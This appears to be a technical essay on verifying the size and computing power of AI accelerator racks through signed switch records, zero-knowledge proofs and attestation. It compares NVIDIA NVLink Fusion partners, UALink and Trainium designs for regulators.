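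One solution is to send the 90 reports to a program that both sides have inspected, running in a protected environment that neither can alter. The program would run all the checks and sign only the count or the yes-or-no answer. The two sides would still need to agree on hardware they both trust.

Alternatively, the operator could give the verifier a hash of the full evidence and disclose the evidence only if a dispute arose. The hash would prevent the operator from substituting different evidence later. The hashed data should include a secret random number, because racks are commonly divided in only a few ways, and a verifier could otherwise hash each likely layout until one matched.

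Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less. They convince a verifier that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. *GSL* (2020) describes software that applies them to cloud computing. An auditor signs a map of the provider's infrastructure, and the provider can then prove to a tenant that its virtual machines are isolated, or in a particular country, without showing the map. *Topology-Hiding Connectivity-Assurance for QKD Inter-Networking* (2026) describes a similar scheme for quantum key distribution networks and suggests that the auditor could be a defence ministry.

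Colombo and colleagues made such proofs more efficient. In their scheme, an operator proves that a route through approved stations exists without revealing the stations or their number. They estimate that a proof for a route of up to 50 stations would take less than about 300 kilobytes. In their tests with up to 64 stations, creating or checking a proof took less than 400 milliseconds.

These overheads might not apply to an NVL72, because the proof would have to show something different. Colombo and colleagues prove that at least one suitable route exists, so their proof only has to cover that route. A regulator would want to know that no forbidden connection exists, so the proof would have to cover every port in the rack. Other schemes can prove isolation, and Colombo and colleagues note that some have proofs whose size does not grow with the network.

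In all these schemes, an auditor signs a map of the network as it stands at one moment. An NVL72's partitions can change within seconds, so its chips would have to sign each new layout themselves. NVIDIA's switch trays currently use ECDSA signatures, whereas Colombo and colleagues use BBS signatures, which suit zero-knowledge proofs. A rack would need either new signing hardware or a trusted program to convert ECDSA-signed evidence into BBS-signed evidence.

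Short answers create two further problems. If the verifier cannot see which chips are behind an answer, two declared racks could both rely on the same hardware, so each answer would need a fixed label, such as a hash of the rack's registered keys. The verifier could also learn more than the operator intended by asking repeated questions. If it may choose any threshold, seven yes-or-no answers would reveal the exact size of the largest partition in a 72-GPU rack. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

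## What changes when other companies' chips join the domain

NVIDIA makes the CPUs, GPUs and switches in a GB200 rack, so a verifier would need only one company's certificates and reference values. Since May 2025, NVIDIA has also let customers put their own processors in NVLink racks through its NVLink Fusion programme. In such a rack, an NVIDIA switch could count accelerators that NVIDIA did not design, but another company would have to vouch for what they are.

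### What NVIDIA sells and what it keeps

When NVIDIA (2025) announced Fusion, it offered one route for CPUs and another for accelerators. A CPU connects to NVIDIA's GPUs through NVLink-C2C, a short-range link between neighbouring chips that NVIDIA says carries 900 GB per second. The CPU's designer licenses the technology from NVIDIA and builds it into the chip, which then does the job that Grace does in a GB200 rack.

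An accelerator from another company, or XPU, connects through a chiplet, a small piece of silicon packaged with others to make one processor. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion*, NVIDIA sells other companies the finished chiplet rather than licensing full NVLink for them to build.

NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025), a set of technical slides, shows how the parts fit together. When one XPU reads another's memory, the request takes this route:

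1. The XPU's compute die sends the request to the chiplet over UCIe, an open standard for connections between dies in one package.
2. The chiplet translates the request into NVLink's format and sends it to an NVSwitch.
3. The switch forwards it to the other XPU's chiplet.
4. That chiplet passes it to its own compute die, and the data returns the same way.

Everything specific to NVLink stays inside the chiplet. The switch tray runs the same control plane as in an all-NVIDIA rack, and the switch chips support partitions.

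At launch, a customer could replace NVIDIA's CPU or its GPU but not both, so every node still had to contain an NVIDIA processor. ServeTheHome attributed this limit to licensing rather than technology. In CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025), NVIDIA's Dion Harris called the two permitted arrangements "a starting point". NVIDIA has since dropped the limit and offers custom CPUs and XPUs together, with any company's network cards.

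Every XPU in a rack still needs NVIDIA's chiplet, and the systems NVIDIA describes also need its switches. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* notes that NVIDIA can sell both for racks whose CPUs, accelerators and network cards all come from other companies.

A verifier cannot assume that a Fusion chip connects to an NVIDIA switch. The chip designer Marvell agreed in March 2026 to supply XPUs and scale-up networks compatible with Fusion, but Liang reports in *NVLink licensing reshapes semiconductor alliance; potential Broadcom truce* that this does not necessarily commit Marvell to supporting NVSwitch.

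### Plans and products in December 2026

The main XPU projects are still plans, and Amazon's is the most prominent. NVIDIA announced in December 2025 that Amazon was designing its Trainium4 accelerator for sixth-generation NVLink, which can join up to 72 XPUs at 3.6 terabytes per second each. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that Amazon now expects Trainium4 systems to start reaching production in the second half of 2027.

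Two smaller chipmakers joined in late 2026. In September, NVIDIA announced that d-Matrix, which makes chips for running trained models, would connect its next-generation Raptor XPUs through Fusion. On November 8, NVIDIA announced a similar plan for the R200 from the Korean company Rebellions. SK Telecom plans to install R200 systems in its data centre, with support from Korea's science ministry.

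MediaTek, a Taiwanese firm, designs accelerators for other companies, which can bring their own XPU architectures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* reports that MediaTek adopted Fusion in September 2026 as NVIDIA invested in its convertible bonds. NVIDIA's motive, in this account, is to keep selling networks and racks to companies that replace its GPUs.

On the CPU side, Fujitsu's MONAKA-X could connect to NVIDIA GPUs in FugakuNEXT, a planned Japanese supercomputer. Qualcomm announced a Fusion CPU in May 2025 but was missing from NVIDIA's partner list in September 2026. Intel is now on the list, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces NVLink Fusion to allow custom CPUs and AI Accelerators* (2025) noted that Intel, AMD and Broadcom were absent at launch.

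Customers can already rent a rack that mixes suppliers to a lesser degree. Amazon's Vera Rubin systems, available since December 1, 2026, combine NVIDIA's GPUs with Amazon's Nitro cards, which handle scale-out networking. Evidence about traffic leaving such a rack would have to come from Amazon's hardware rather than NVIDIA's.

### Three kinds of rack

The effect on attestation depends on which part comes from another company. The table shows who would probably have to supply the evidence for three kinds of rack.

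| | Outside CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs | Outside XPUs, NVIDIA switches | UALink rack, no NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies the key in each accelerator | NVIDIA | The XPU's maker, and perhaps NVIDIA for the chiplet | The accelerator's maker |
| Who publishes reference values | NVIDIA, and the CPU's maker for the CPU | The XPU's maker, and NVIDIA for the switches | The makers of the accelerators and switches |
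| Who can check the evidence | Anyone with both companies' values | Anyone to whom the XPU's maker gives its values | Anyone to whom each maker gives its values |
| What an NVLink switch can record | All 72 GPUs | Up to 72 endpoints, but not their computing power | Nothing |

In every case, a company that can certify keys for real chips can also certify them for imaginary ones.

### An outside CPU with NVIDIA GPUs

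Replacing the CPU makes little difference to a count of the GPUs in the domain, because the CPU doesn't use the NVLink network, as ServeTheHome notes. Every NVLink still runs from an NVIDIA GPU to an NVIDIA switch, so the GPU and the switch could sign the same records whether the CPU came from NVIDIA, Intel or Fujitsu.

The CPU matters more for connections that the switches cannot record. In NVIDIA's slides, a custom CPU shares its memory with its attached GPUs. Two GPUs in different partitions might exchange data through that memory, as they can with Extended GPU Memory in a GB200 rack. The setting that prevents this could now be in another company's firmware, and a verifier would need that company's reference values to interpret it.

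The slides also show PCIe connections on the custom CPU, where an operator might be able to attach extra accelerators. These would be much slower to reach than a GPU on NVLink, and no NVSwitch would detect them.

A tenant who wants confidential computing also has to trust the CPU, which protects the virtual machine that controls the GPUs. Fusion supports Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors, which have different confidential-computing designs and forms of evidence. Intel's attestation service can already check an Intel CPU together with NVIDIA GPUs, but a Fujitsu CPU would need a verifier that can check Fujitsu's evidence.

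### An outside XPU behind an NVIDIA switch

An XPU with an NVIDIA chiplet combines silicon from two companies in one package, and either part could hold a signing key. The compute die's key would show that the accelerator is genuine, such as a real Trainium4, while the chiplet's would show that an NVLink ends in genuine NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA has not said publicly whether the chiplet has an attestation key.

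Neither the chiplet's key nor the compute die's key would be enough alone. A genuine chiplet could be packaged with almost any compute die, since UCIe is an open standard and NVLink Fusion is meant to admit many designs. The compute die reaches NVLink only through the chiplet, so it would depend on the chiplet to identify the switch at the other end. To link the two, the manufacturer could record both public keys when it packages the parts and sign them as a pair.

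The switch could still provide strong evidence of the number of endpoints. At 3.6 terabytes per second, an XPU would presumably use 36 links, the same as a Rubin GPU, so a full rack of 72 would leave no switch ports free, although a design with fewer links would leave some.

It is less clear how the control plane would identify each XPU. NVIDIA assigns every GPU a number during manufacture, and it might do the same for the chiplets. If so, a regulator's register would track the chiplets rather than the processors attached to them. The register would still work if the manufacturer could show which processor each chiplet was attached to, since the two stay together for the life of the package.

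Amazon presents a further difficulty because it would both design the Trainium4 and operate the racks. When Amazon runs NVIDIA GPUs, a regulator who distrusts Amazon can at least get evidence from chips with NVIDIA certificates. In a Trainium4 rack, Amazon would certify the accelerators and could also supply the CPUs and the Nitro cards. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes Nitro as preventing even Amazon's employees from reaching customers' data, but a regulator investigating Amazon would still be relying on security hardware that Amazon designed.

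NVIDIA's switches would therefore be more useful as witnesses in this rack than in one full of NVIDIA GPUs. Amazon could certify 72 nonexistent accelerators, but it could not produce matching port records without the switches' keys. Amazon would still administer the switch trays, so the port records would need the same protection from Amazon as from any other rack's administrator.

*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 chips to outside buyers in 2027. In those buyers' data centres, Amazon would have made the chips but would not operate them. The Trainium3 does not use NVLink, so NVIDIA's switches could not provide independent evidence there.

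### A rack with no NVLink switch

UALink is an open standard for scale-up networks, which companies including AMD developed as an alternative to NVLink. Kurtis Bowman, who chairs the consortium that publishes it, expects products in 2027, according to Converge Digest. SemiAnalysis' *UALink* explains that AMD's Helios generation of racks runs the UALink protocol over Ethernet switches to form domains of 72 accelerators.

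A verifier could receive a report of "72 endpoints" from a Helios rack, but every signature on it would have to come from AMD or the switch maker, not NVIDIA.

UALink switches could also be good witnesses. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025) describes a pod in which each switch has one port for each accelerator. In a pod of 72, any one switch could therefore list all 72 accelerators, as a single NVSwitch chip can in a GB200 rack, and its list should match those of the pod's other switches.

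The accelerators' identifiers would not prove which chips are sending traffic. UALink gives each accelerator a 10-bit number for routing, which limits a pod to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 accelerators. Accelerators in different pods can have the same number, and ten bits are far too few for a cryptographic identity. A switch that reports traffic from accelerator 17 shows only that the address is in use, so the report would also need the accelerator's certified key to identify the chip.

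Ethernet switches may complicate the count further, because an Ethernet port can usually connect to another switch as easily as to an accelerator. If an operator can rewire a Helios rack so that some ports connect to other switches, 72 occupied ports would not necessarily mean 72 accelerators.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing UALink* explains that UALink's designers first left security to other software, then introduced a framework called UALinkSec in version 0.7 of the specification. UALinkSec encrypts and authenticates traffic between accelerators. Like NVLink encryption, it protects the customer's data but doesn't show a verifier how many accelerators share the network.

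UALink 2.0 brings the standard closer to NVLink. Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026) lists computing inside the switch among the additions. If UALink switches compute on confidential data, customers will have a reason to attest them, as with NVSwitches.

The same release includes a management specification. Bowman told Converge Digest that it provides centralised control through industry-standard interfaces. A common interface would let an auditor collect layouts from several manufacturers' racks with one program. The layouts would still need signatures, since the operator would control the management software.

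Domains on other networks would need their own sources of evidence. Broadcom has published a rival design, Scale-Up Ethernet, according to APNIC's *Scale up fabrics* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* reports that Amazon's current Trainium3 systems use PCIe switches and that Amazon plans to move to UALink later. By 2028, Amazon could have Trainium racks on PCIe, UALink and NVLink, and a regulator counting all its domains would then need evidence from three kinds of switch.

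### What 72 endpoints can compute

Suppose an NVIDIA switch signs a report that a rack of XPUs has 72 endpoints, all in one partition. The regulator now knows how many accelerators can share memory over NVLink, but needs other evidence to estimate what the rack can do. Even a correct count can be misleading, as three of the systems already mentioned show:

| Domain | Accelerators | Eight-bit operations per second, each | Whole domain |
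|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 5 quadrillion | 360 quadrillion |
| Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 2.5 quadrillion | 362 quadrillion |
| Trainium4, if a domain has 72 | 72 | At least 7.5 quadrillion | At least 543 quadrillion |

The Trainium3 figure comes from Converge Digest, which gives 362 quadrillion operations per second for 144 chips. By this measure, the Amazon system matches the GB200 rack but uses twice as many accelerators. The Trainium4 estimate is based on Amazon's goal of tripling Trainium3's eight-bit speed. A rule that counted endpoints would treat the Trainium4 domain as equal to the GB200 rack, although it would be at least 50% faster.

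The gap could be larger for specialised chips. An XPU that d-Matrix designed to serve models may produce tokens very quickly but be poorly suited to training, while 72 training chips might be an expensive way to serve a small model. A regulator would need to decide which activity it cared about before choosing a performance figure.

Amazon's new Trainium3SR shows that even deciding what to count can be hard. It pairs Trainium3 accelerators with a chip that stores data in very fast on-chip memory and handles the token-by-token part of generating an answer. Dotson reports that Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the added chips. If a rule counted only the Trainium3 accelerators, output could rise by a factor of up to 5.5 without changing the count.

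A useful topology claim would therefore list each accelerator's type and rated performance as well as its connections. The rating would have to specify a number format, since a chip can be much faster at four-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. For serving models, it should also include memory capacity and bandwidth. The manufacturer would sign the rating, and the device's attestation would show which chip model the rating covered.

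Total processing performance, the unit in US export rules, would be a suitable measure of arithmetic speed. Based on the figures in the table, a Trainium3 scores about 20,000 and a Blackwell GPU about 40,000. The 144-chip Trainium3 domain and the 72-GPU rack therefore each total about 2.9 million, and these totals are a much better comparison than the chip counts.

Bandwidth figures also need a common definition. NVIDIA's product page lists sixth-generation NVLink at 3.6 terabytes per second per XPU, but the d-Matrix announcement lists it at 3. NVIDIA has published both numbers for its own Rubin GPU, so the difference probably comes from how NVIDIA counts traffic rather than a slower link.

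If a law put heavier duties on faster chips, manufacturers would have a motive to understate their chips' speed. Xie and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis has run its own tests on the Trainium3, so auditors can check chips that they can rent or buy. These tests set a lower bound, since a chip that reaches 2 quadrillion operations per second in a test might run faster with better software.

Ratings also change before a chip reaches customers. Amazon planned for the Trainium4 to be six times as fast as the Trainium3 at four-bit arithmetic, then raised the figure to ten in December 2026. A regulator should probably wait for a chip's final, signed rating before using it in a rule.

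### More signers and a longer chain

The main argument for opening NVLink to other companies is that a regulator could use one type of port record for many kinds of chip if Amazon, Rebellions and MediaTek's customers all put their accelerators behind NVIDIA switches. Without NVLink Fusion, each company might choose a different network, and the regulator would have to learn how to check every one. If NVIDIA builds its planned domains of up to 1,152 accelerators, the same type of record would cover much larger machines.

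Chips from other manufacturers could also make the evidence harder to forge. Someone who stole NVIDIA's certifying keys could fake both the GPUs and the switches in an all-NVIDIA rack. To convincingly fake a rack that combined Rebellions' accelerators with NVIDIA's switches, they would also need certificates from Rebellions. This could matter to treaty parties that do not want all their evidence to depend on one American manufacturer.

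The second company's signature adds less if it covers only the compute die. NVIDIA's chiplet is at one end of each NVLink and NVIDIA's switch is at the other, so NVIDIA could still forge a complete set of link records. The XPU's signature would prove that an accelerator exists, but the verifier would rely on NVIDIA alone for evidence of how it connects to the others. A more independent design would let compute dies authenticate each other through the chiplets and switches, using keys that NVIDIA does not certify.

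Commercial ties to NVIDIA may also limit the other chipmakers' independence. Besides its $3.5 billion investment in MediaTek, NVIDIA has put $2 billion into Marvell and announced a $5 billion investment in Intel. A rival government might hesitate to treat these companies as independent witnesses, although the investments do not imply that they would falsify evidence for NVIDIA.

The argument against openness is that a rack's evidence could be only as good as the evidence from its weakest manufacturer. NVIDIA has spent several GPU generations developing attestation, but a start-up's first large product might have weak firmware checks or no signed reports. If 71 accelerators return valid evidence and one cannot, the switch could still count 72 endpoints. The verifier would then have to reject the whole rack or accept one device whose maker, firmware and speed it could not confirm.

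Adding companies also adds keys to protect and reference values to keep current. A chip from MediaTek's design service might combine a customer's architecture, MediaTek's engineering, another firm's manufacturing and NVIDIA's chiplet. Somebody has to install its secret key, certify it and publish new reference values after every firmware update. If the customer also operates the data centre, a regulator may prefer that MediaTek do this.

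In August 2026, NVIDIA introduced NVHBM, memory with a built-in NVIDIA controller, and named Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, as the first to work on it. An XPU with this memory would depend on NVIDIA for memory access as well as for its NVLinks. That could help NVIDIA detect a counterfeit, but it would also make the XPU's evidence less independent of NVIDIA.

I would expect Fusion to improve a count of endpoints more than it improves evidence about them.

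### What common standards would settle

SPDM would let a verifier request signed measurements from different companies' chips in the same way, and CoRIM would give their reference values a common format. Neither standard requires a company to publish those values, and both allow the evidence itself to differ between companies. Hopper GPUs, for example, list their neighbouring switches in SPDM's manufacturer-specific data. An XPU could follow SPDM and still omit its neighbours, or report them in a form that NVIDIA's verifier could not read.

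Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is an open-source design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into their own chips. A chip with Caliptra derives its signing keys from a secret in the hardware and the measurements of its firmware. A small XPU company could use this design instead of inventing its own, and outside researchers can inspect the source code for mistakes.

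Caliptra's open design doesn't prove that a particular chip contains an unaltered copy of it. The manufacturer still has to certify the chip's identity key, and a dishonest manufacturer could keep a copy of that key outside the chip. Caliptra also doesn't count NVLinks, rate a chip's speed or bind an XPU to the rack where an inspector first saw it. It would give each accelerator a more trustworthy key for signing such information, if the chip's designer connected the right hardware to Caliptra.

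Verifiers also need somewhere to get certificates. NVIDIA provides its own through NVIDIA Device Identity Services. Amazon, d-Matrix and Rebellions would each need an equivalent and a way to announce that a key was no longer trustworthy. A shared directory would spare verifiers some work, but its manager would be another party they had to trust.

NVIDIA's public material on Fusion sets no attestation requirements for partners' chips. *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* lists "integrating security" among the tasks a proven platform can make easier, but does not specify a signing key, a root of trust or a report that an XPU must produce. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's device attestation guide covers the sixth-generation switch chip and several network products, but does not list the Fusion chiplet. Partners' contracts or private manuals may contain requirements, but an outside verifier cannot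 consult them.

NVIDIA could enforce such requirements because it supplies the chiplet and the control plane. It could design the fabric manager to give routes only to XPUs with valid evidence. This would keep unidentified accelerators out of the domain, but it would also give NVIDIA power over competitors' products. Some chipmakers might choose UALink or Ethernet to avoid that, and their accelerators would then not be connected to NVIDIA's switches.
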